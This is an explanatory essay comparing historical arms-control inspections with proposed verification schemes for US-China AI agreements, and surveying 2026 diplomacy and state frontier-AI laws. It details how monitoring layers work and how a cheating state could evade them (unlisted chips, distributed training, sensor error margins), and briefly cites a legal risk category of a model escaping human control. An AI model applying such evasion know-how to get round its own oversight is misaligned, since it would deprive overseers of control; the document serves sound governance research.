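By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned programmes, planning to resume them after sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this largely to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones that kept him safe. He lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes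 also protected him. Almost all the obstructed visits involved these kinds of sites, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

The fear had some basis. According to the Arms Control Association, two American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a *Washington Post* report from March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The former inspector Scott Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during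 a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not offer proof of every claim.

Washington mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme for years before the defection of Saddam's son-in-law helped expose it, so the lack of direct evidence reassured few people. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened.

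The pattern of obstructed visits is good evidence that Iraq feared exposure, but that fear was probably not the only thing that prevented a deal. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes other obstacles. New admissions made the end of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place, and Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own subordinates. The United States also wanted to remove Saddam, so Iraq could expect some punishment even if it complied, and less revealing inspections would not have changed that.

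### Warships without inspectors

Keiger (2006) compares the inspections in Iraq with those in Germany after the First World War and finds that each lasted barely seven years. The wider disarmament talks of the 1920s and 1930s support Coe and Vaynman's argument more clearly than the Iraqi case does, because the same governments agreed on some weapons but not others.

The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage because it expected to notice large ones.

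Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be used in a war. British and French officials believed such inspections had worked in Germany. France demanded them in any general agreement, but Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

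Britain worried about what inspections would reveal to its friends as well as its enemies. They might have shown France how little Britain's Locarno guarantee was worth. One layer of a security arrangement, such as monitoring, can therefore weaken another, such as a guarantee.

### Two rounds of missile talks

In the first round of the talks that led to the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would also study its permitted weapons.

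American officials later realised that they could not accept their own inspection proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Critics joked that the inspectors could even visit the factory that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

Both governments changed their minds in the second round, from 1985 to 1987. American engineers designed an X-ray check for the Votkinsk plant that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they had come to think that the armed forces mainly wanted to hide incompetence.

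This second change is hard to explain with a theory based on national security. The secrets were much the same as before, but different people were judging how much they mattered.

### Could domestic politics explain the failures?

Many earlier scholars, including Allan Krass and Nancy Gallagher, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Hawks in Washington, for example, often demanded more inspections than Moscow would allow. Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets makes these disputes hard to settle. If inspections exposed no secrets, both governments could accept as many as the most suspicious faction wanted.

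The reply works for opponents whose real concern is cheating, but less well for those who think an agreement concedes too much or who use verification as a pretext for rejecting it. The appendix records that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they did not want because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. The access a government demands is therefore weak evidence of how much access it needs.

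Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in important cases, but not that it caused all of that spending, since some of those races would probably have continued without it.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities, receive visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

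American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater but would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. In the model's terms, they thought its inspections fell below the lower limit and also exceeded the upper one. This is plausible because, as Daley points out, a fermenter that could produce biological agents may be in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets.

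Protecting biodefence was already an American priority in the 1990s. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States gave up a chance to inspect Russian facilities, mainly to shield its own defensive work. It did so even though it had discovered an enormous secret Soviet programme and was unsure whether all of it had ended. But the protocol negotiators also quarrelled over export controls, and inspections that revealed less would not have settled that dispute.

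### Ways to reveal less

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers or let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. If it withholds something, it has to try to show its compliance in another way. But a sheet over a machine may hide a violation as well as a trade secret, so managed access can make violations harder to detect while it protects secrets. It helps most when hosts cover things that have little to do with the agreement.

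An information barrier puts a simple computer between the measuring device and the inspector. When a host presents an object as a nuclear warhead, the full radiation reading could reveal the warhead's design. The computer therefore compares the reading with agreed limits, shows the inspector only a green or red lamp, and erases the data.

The host may fear that a barrier built by the inspectors contains a hidden transmitter like the antennas in Iraq, while the inspectors may fear that one built by the host has a lamp that always turns green. The two sides can reduce both risks by vetting the design together and making several copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and another to take apart.

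*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes the aim as "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit held. A fixed camera offers more of this control than a human inspector, who can look around and remember what is there. Old, familiar technology also helps because explaining how it works reveals little. Even equipment with a narrow function can cause disputes. Soviet officials later complained that the American scanner at the missile plant recorded images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

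Yes-or-no answers can also reveal too much when combined. If inspectors may choose a new threshold for each question, ten answers are enough to identify one value among 1,024. An agreement therefore has to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

A neutral third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied, as UNSCOM was supposed to do. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both states trust the monitor to report violations honestly and keep spies out.

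### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applies these ideas to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and a joint body would check the declarations. Daley argues that better monitoring may make such an agreement harder to reach.

Chip-use records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications, they might reveal far more. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

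A government that fears inspections will reveal too much will restrict the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents can then use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the government's fear worse.

Whether better analysis narrows the room for agreement depends on two effects that Daley does not measure. Suppose new software halves the data B needs to detect a violation but lets B infer three times as much from each item. Total exposure then rises by half. If B could infer only one and a half times as much, exposure would fall by a quarter. Better satellites can also avoid the problem, since they need no consent.

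In the INF talks, concern about revealing too much made agreement easier, because American officials lowered their own demands when they saw what Soviet inspectors might learn. That depended on both sides expecting inspections at home. It might not happen if one country had a large lead in AI and much more to hide, and Daley doubts that a leading country would join at all if it expected its advantage to last.

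Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Designers would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, test how much other information leaks when a rival repeats questions or combines sources, and let the inspected state audit what the monitors kept. Daley expects this to slow the loop but not stop it.

### How far confidentiality technology helps

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. Two parties can inspect every byte of a program, run it on private data and see only the agreed result. Human inspectors cannot similarly guarantee that they will forget what else they saw. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated an exchange of this kind in which each party kept its own data private.

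The organisations in the demonstration wanted to cooperate. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial AI, but warns against assuming it would withstand attacks by the United States or China. For state secrets, Harack suggests running the checks in a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design that does not require rivals to trust the same chips. The verifier would receive only digital fingerprints of the work and could later demand that random samples be checked in an isolated facility, which would release only an answer in an agreed format. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds a gateway to remove hidden signals, such as those in the timing of network traffic. Nobody has yet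 tested either proposed system between hostile states.

Even perfect cryptography cannot hide what the agreed answer itself reveals. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that a zero-knowledge proof could still let a reader reconstruct a secret system if the claim it proves is specific enough. Some methods also protect less than their names suggest. Baker and colleagues found that the zero-knowledge proofs available for AI in early 2025 did not hide a model's architecture. Similarly, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that the outputs of commercial services that shield users' data from the provider may still reveal more than intended.

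The agreed question may also be hard to write. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that INF inspectors could tell missiles apart by objectively measuring the neutrons they gave off, but that no comparable test detects an AI system's harmful effects in advance. It would be much easier for a barrier to report whether a training run exceeded a limit on computation than whether the resulting model was dangerous.

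*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends the simpler measure of building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that fewer secrets are near the monitors. This would reduce the risk of exposing military secrets whatever technology the monitors used, but it would not protect the laboratories' own methods or help where military and commercial work already share chips.

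These tools therefore answer part of Daley's argument. They can limit what a monitoring channel reveals, but they cannot stop a rival from combining its output with other intelligence, and governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Errors would also make the limits harder to keep. Cankaya notes that a fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. The proposed response is a series of investigations that each disclose more until the cause is clear. The two governments would have to agree on those steps beforehand, and Cankaya leaves open what they should be.

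## Proposed layers for an agreement between states on AI

Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, although they could count Soviet missile silos. A data centre that trains a new AI model may look the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that a state can learn little about the details of a rival's computing without the rival's cooperation. Most proposals therefore combine intelligence gathering with layers of verification that the inspected state would have to accept.

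### Why proposals focus on chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to build an advanced model. Compute means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Algorithms and data take up so little space that inspectors could hardly keep track of them. Electricity is easier to measure, but most of it goes to other uses. AI chips are physical objects made for one kind of work, and a large project needs thousands of them. According to Harack and colleagues, these chips outperform others by so much that developers will probably keep needing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the chips' supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

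Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. A much lower threshold would require inspecting ordinary computers, while a much higher one might miss dangerous projects. They acknowledge that a powerful model might also do harm running on a small number of chips, which their threshold would not cover.

An agreement focused on compute can cover more than the amount of computation. States could also agree to test large models for dangerous abilities before release, to keep weapons data out of training, or to share access to their best models. To check any of these promises, state B has to know which models, data and code state A used on its chips.

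### Four things to check

Suppose states A and B agree that a joint body must test every large model before its release. A declares three data centres with 100,000 chips in total and reports what the chips did. Baker and colleagues divide B's task of verifying these claims into four checks.

1. **Are the declared uses accurate?** A may report that 40,000 chips spent three months training a translation model when they were training something else.
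2. **Do the declared uses comply?** A may describe a model truthfully but release it without the required test, hoping that B fails to notice.
3. **Do the known data centres have undeclared uses?** A may report the translation model correctly but leave out a second project on the other 60,000 chips.
4. **Are there hidden data centres?** A may have another 20,000 chips at a secret site, or spread over many small ones.

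If A passes all four checks, it has no way to carry out a large violation. But A can cheat on any check that B does badly, so by the weakest-route rule the regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

Some promises need fewer checks. If A promises only to test a particular model, B must confirm that A tested the right model and that it passed, but doesn't have to search for hidden data centres. A promise not to train a certain kind of model requires all four checks, because A could break it on any large group of chips.

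### The six layers

A layer in Baker and colleagues' strict sense could do all four checks by itself, so six working layers would let B check everything in six separate ways. The table summarizes their assessment of each layer. The pairings in the fourth column are not theirs, but the strengths they describe suggest them.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Layer that best covers it | Readiness |
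|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code and data inside the chip | Hard to secure against a state, and hard to repair | Network taps, which B can vet separately | Basic versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data that pass between chips | May capture only part of the traffic | Analog sensors, which also register work that causes little traffic | Needs new hardware and analysis methods |
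| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs | Imprecise, so small violations may go unnoticed | Chip security features, which are more precise | Simple devices, but unsolved analysis problems |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know and choose to report | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Technical layers, which do not rely on anyone's conscience | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Staff may lie convincingly | National intelligence, which can contradict a rehearsed story | Could start soon |
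| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports and hacked data | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Technical layers, whose records both sides can examine | Already in use |

The chip-based layer starts with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of every job, which B would compare with A's declarations. A second feature, confidential computing, would let B run agreed tests on A's model without seeing the model. To deal with hidden data centres, chips could slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. If B issued the licences, B could cripple A's AI industry. In a milder version, A issues its own licences, and B can see each one but cannot block it.

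This layer could give the most exact evidence, but chip designers usually put speed ahead of security. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. New software can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might also distrust the companies that design and make the other's chips.

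Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem. They can be simple enough for both sides to examine, and technicians can fit them to chips already in use. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so B can check whether the job A declared would have produced that traffic. Capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware around the chips. B also learns little from taps if the data are encrypted and A keeps the key.

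With analog sensors, B measures power use and similar signals, estimates how much computing the chips did, and subtracts the declared jobs. It also re-runs random pieces of those jobs to check that they were real. If the estimate for A's 100,000 chips could be wrong by 5%, as many as 5,000 chips might be doing undeclared work. Greater precision may require a sensor for every chip. Nvidia's H100 shipments for 2024 alone were estimated at 1.5 to 2 million, so making and installing the sensors would be a large project.

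B also needs a place to analyse A's secret data. Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre where B supplies and runs the computers while A controls what leaves the building. The tests could follow a fixed program, but its designers would have to foresee every trick A might try. Human auditors could adapt the tests, but would remember what they saw. An AI auditor could also adapt them, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards, though both would have to trust it.

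Taps and sensors only work at data centres where they are installed, so Baker and colleagues add another mechanism to each of these two layers. One mechanism could be for inspectors to track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and the other for manufacturers to seal servers in enclosures that block forbidden work. Either could go with the taps, and the other with the sensors.

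The three remaining layers depend on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees could read some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. The programme might also offer anonymity and rewards. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in time, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If A confined the violation to 20 people, that chance would drop to 18%, and A would presumably choose the 20 most loyal.

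Interviews may reveal things that staff do not volunteer, for instance when their accounts contradict each other. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies instead of its own inspectors. Countries without strong agencies might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has good reason to expose the other's violations.

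Baker and colleagues also list 15 weaker mechanisms, including satellite images, financial audits and information from companies that supply data centres. A determined state could get around each of them, but doing so would cost money and usually involve more people, any of whom might reveal the evasion.

The technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers solve several hard problems, most of which were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. These sums are very small compared with the cost of the chips. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing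 AI development.

### How independent are the layers?

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent". As a test of that claim, the table lists developments that would each weaken several layers at once.

| Development | Layers it weakens |
|---|---|
| A type of chip has a hidden flaw | Chip features, and taps or sensors if B tests A's work on the same type of chip |
| The first count of chips is incomplete | Chip features, taps and sensors |
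| Training spreads over many small sites | Chip features, taps and sensors |
| Better algorithms need fewer chips | All six, to different degrees |
| AI replaces staff | Whistleblowers and interviews, and partly intelligence |
| A withdraws from the agreement | All except national intelligence |

The reliance on counting chips matters most for hidden data centres. Suppose each of the six layers has a 0.4 chance of revealing one. If the layers are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 0.95. But A may have bought the chips before monitoring began and left them off its declaration. Old chips may lack the security features, nobody has fitted them with taps or sensors, and inspectors cannot follow chips they do not know about. If the three technical layers all fail for this reason, the other three give a combined chance of 0.78. If A also keeps the team so small that each of those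 three has only a 0.1 chance, the combined chance falls to 0.27.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Locks on chips help only after someone has located the chip factories and perhaps the older data centres, and they expect that search to involve satellite images and less technical methods. They therefore call the locks only partly redundant with the other mechanisms that address hidden data centres. Inspectors in Iraq and at Soviet missile bases faced a similar difficulty because they too started from a declared list.

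The technical layers can also share suppliers and equipment. To re-run a job exactly, B may want the same type of chip that A used. If that type of chip has a hidden flaw, B's test may repeat the error it is supposed to find. B could ask A to convert the program for a different chip, or B could compare the results with a model of how the chip should behave. Simulating every step of an AI chip would be about 10,000 times as expensive as using the real one, so B could do that only for tiny samples.

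Baker and colleagues describe only one off-chip method of checking whether declared models comply, which is to test them on separate, secured computers. The tap and sensor layers would both depend on it. B could use different computers and tests for each layer, but if the layers shared them, they would fail together.

More efficient algorithms affect every layer because they reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. Suppose a forbidden training run now takes 10,000 chips and better algorithms halve that number each year. After one year, the run needs 5,000 chips, which A could hide among its 100,000 because B's sensors have a 5% error. After three years, it needs 1,250. A smaller project is also easier to hide from satellites and probably involves fewer technicians and suppliers who could report it. The agreement could lower its threshold each year, but B would then have to inspect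 smaller and smaller data centres.

Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to keep the newest AI capabilities under observation while governments prepare defences. They do not expect it to hold back a given capability forever. States could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, but they would also give up many benefits of AI.

AI may weaken the layers that depend on people by doing more of the work. If a few managers and many AI agents can run a project, inspectors have fewer people to interview and fewer people could report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove this behaviour, but anyone who removed it could also become a whistleblower.

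Taps, sensors, access to chip records, formal whistleblower programmes and interviews also share a legal basis, because they all depend on A's consent. If A left the agreement, B might keep its satellites, agents and intercepted messages but lose nearly everything else. The United States was in this position when Russia suspended New START.

Some connections between layers help B. A cannot tamper with chips or sensors without engineers and managers who know about it, so a good whistleblower programme makes the technical layers harder to defeat. Baker and colleagues' claim holds up better between the technical layers and those that depend on people than within either group. For hidden data centres, B might have closer to two independent layers than six.

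### Inspectors in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for immature technology. To find out where chips are, for example, states could develop chips that prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. Or they could immediately start sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras.

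They also suggest a physical way to prevent large training runs. Technicians could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the equipment but would not need to see A's code.

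Physical access works best when inspectors can answer a question by counting or looking. They can't tell by looking at a server whether the model on it has passed a safety test. They could learn more with access to the code, but this can create the transparency–security trade-off, because they would also see what A most wants to protect.

Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, and they say most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research before they can be used. They recommend keeping track of chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because developers may be able to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors might then have to monitor even relatively small sites, such as those with about 5,000 chips.

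### What states could verify now and later

Harack and colleagues compare several types of AI agreement and estimate how well states could verify each, today and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
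| Pooling resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Political limits arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. For data centres, one possible scheme would combine purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have inspected, where one state could test the other's work without seeing its secrets. This resembles Baker and colleagues' off-chip layers. Weapons are harder to monitor because they move around and armed forces do not want rivals to examine them.

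The five-year estimate is more hopeful than it may look, because Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and an agreement might have to cover that work.

Harack and colleagues answer "no" for data centres today, but Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements very soon. The disagreement is mostly about how much access governments will allow, and less about what the technology can do. Scher and Thiergart expect determined governments to open their data centres, while Harack and colleagues want a system that works even when governments insist on secrecy. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report.

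Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could cooperate on verification, then examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "this model passed these tests before its release" could be checked, unlike "our AI is safe".

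Shih and colleagues also discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The word "complementary" suggests that states would combine them to cover different parts of the task. In Baker and colleagues' plan, by contrast, each layer could in principle do the whole job. Shih and colleagues find that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and recommend more research and testing together with public authorities and industry. They also want both countries to be able to trust the research itself. One country might reject even a reliable sensor if only the other's engineers had designed and tested it.

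Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI. The agreement would limit the scale of training and restrict some research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. The researchers consider verification essential because the coalition's members would not trust one another. Limits on research would be especially hard to verify by counting chips, since developing a new algorithm may require few chips or none until someone tests it.

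### Adding trade penalties

None of the six layers deters A unless discovered violations are penalized. Baker and colleagues leave the details of enforcement to others, but the possible penalties they list include sanctions, export controls, loss of shared AI benefits, withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. Trade penalties are less dangerous than attacks, and B can increase them in steps.

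Trade can also reward compliance. Baker and colleagues point out that US export controls on AI chips block harmless uses along with military ones. If the United States could verify how foreign buyers used the chips, it could allow more sales. Buyers would then have a reason to follow the rules, because breaking them would mean losing access to chips.

The strength of this penalty depends on how much A needs B's chips. Suppose A would gain 10 from an undetected violation, and B would certainly respond to a detected one by cutting off chips worth 20 to A. The deterrence condition then requires a detection probability of at least 0.33. If A learns to make most of its own chips and the loss falls to 5, the required probability doubles to 0.67.

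China may be moving in that direction. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence. Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, but thinks China is probably many years behind. A threat to withhold chips might therefore still matter to China, though less each year.

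The United States already restricts chip exports for reasons unrelated to any AI agreement. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If China expects such restrictions however it behaves, the threat of them is a weaker reason to comply. For export controls to work as a penalty, Washington would have to promise to relax some of them in return for verified compliance, and China would have to believe the promise would outlast the current president.

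The H200 export licences include some checks. The Next Web reports that a laboratory based in the United States must verify each shipment and that Chinese buyers must certify that they will not put the chips to military use. Sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's US sales, and the deal includes a 25% revenue share. These conditions apply only to sales to China and do not verify what either country does with its own AI models.

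B also has to decide whom to punish. A company in A might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or with the government's secret approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations, because they should notice violations before foreign inspectors do. If A's government reports the company, B can limit the penalty to that company. If inspectors find a violation that A's government should have seen but did not report, B has reason to suspect the government too.

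Third countries could also weaken the penalty. If a country outside the agreement has large data centres, A could use chips there that it can no longer buy. Baker and colleagues propose using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. That would make chips easier to track, but countries outside the agreement might see it as an attempt to keep them behind.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

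By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had announced any arrangement for checking the other's data centres, chips or models.

| Subject | Status | Announced means of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments confirmed them in September | None |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments confirmed it in September | None |
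| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent said in November that he expected it | None |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent said the two presidents agreed on it in November | None |

The talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of that meeting, but the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not include export controls on chips, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

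The White House announced the alert channel and the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" a few days later, after the two presidents met in Washington. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese version of the announcement refers to an "AI Dialogue". In both versions, the next exchange is due in November at the latest.

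Some people compared the incident channel to Cold War telephone hotlines. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

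In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules, while President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

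Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without them. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule on the use of AI, but it would be very hard to verify. An inspector might find a button for human approval in a command system but not learn whether officers think before they press it. Harack and colleagues also rate weapons as the area where verification is most limited.

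The incident channel depends on each country's willingness to report on itself. If country B receives no alert, it cannot tell whether country A had no incident or hid one. Other layers could help, since a whistleblower or an intelligence agency might later reveal a hidden incident. But an agreement would have to define which incidents A must report, or B could not show that A had broken a rule.

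Exchanging testing methods may be the most useful step for later verification. It needs no access to data centres, and B cannot judge whether A's models comply until both countries know what counts as a valid test. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami.

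## How rules for AI companies combine disclosure, audits and penalties

The United States and China have not announced any checks on each other's AI models, but three American states have passed laws that open large AI developers to some outside scrutiny. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and is the only one in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits start a year later.

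The laws share a basic structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must publish how it manages the most serious risks, report certain incidents and pay a fine if it breaks the rules.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois thresholds are the same.

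California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Smaller harms are excluded, even if they are common. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

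A fixed computing threshold will become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a state department can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No |
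| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

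The New York deadline and fine come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which reports that the state has opened registration for large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois fines and start dates.

### Safety frameworks as commitments

Before any law required it, several AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they would judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what precautions they would take. Without a law, little besides reputation holds a company to these promises. California's SB 53 makes the framework a soft commitment device by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so, according to California Legislature analysts.

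The framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of the model, and risks from the company's own use of it. But the company chooses the thresholds and precautions. One developer might promise not to release any model that can help a novice make a virus, while another might promise only that senior staff will consider the matter. Both have described their approach, but the second can hardly break its promise. The duty to comply may encourage vague frameworks, since a precise promise carries more legal risk.

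A company can also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Customers and journalists can then see which promises the company has dropped, though they cannot make it restore them.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

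### Incidents and internal risks

Incident reports can show that a framework's precautions have failed. Under SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

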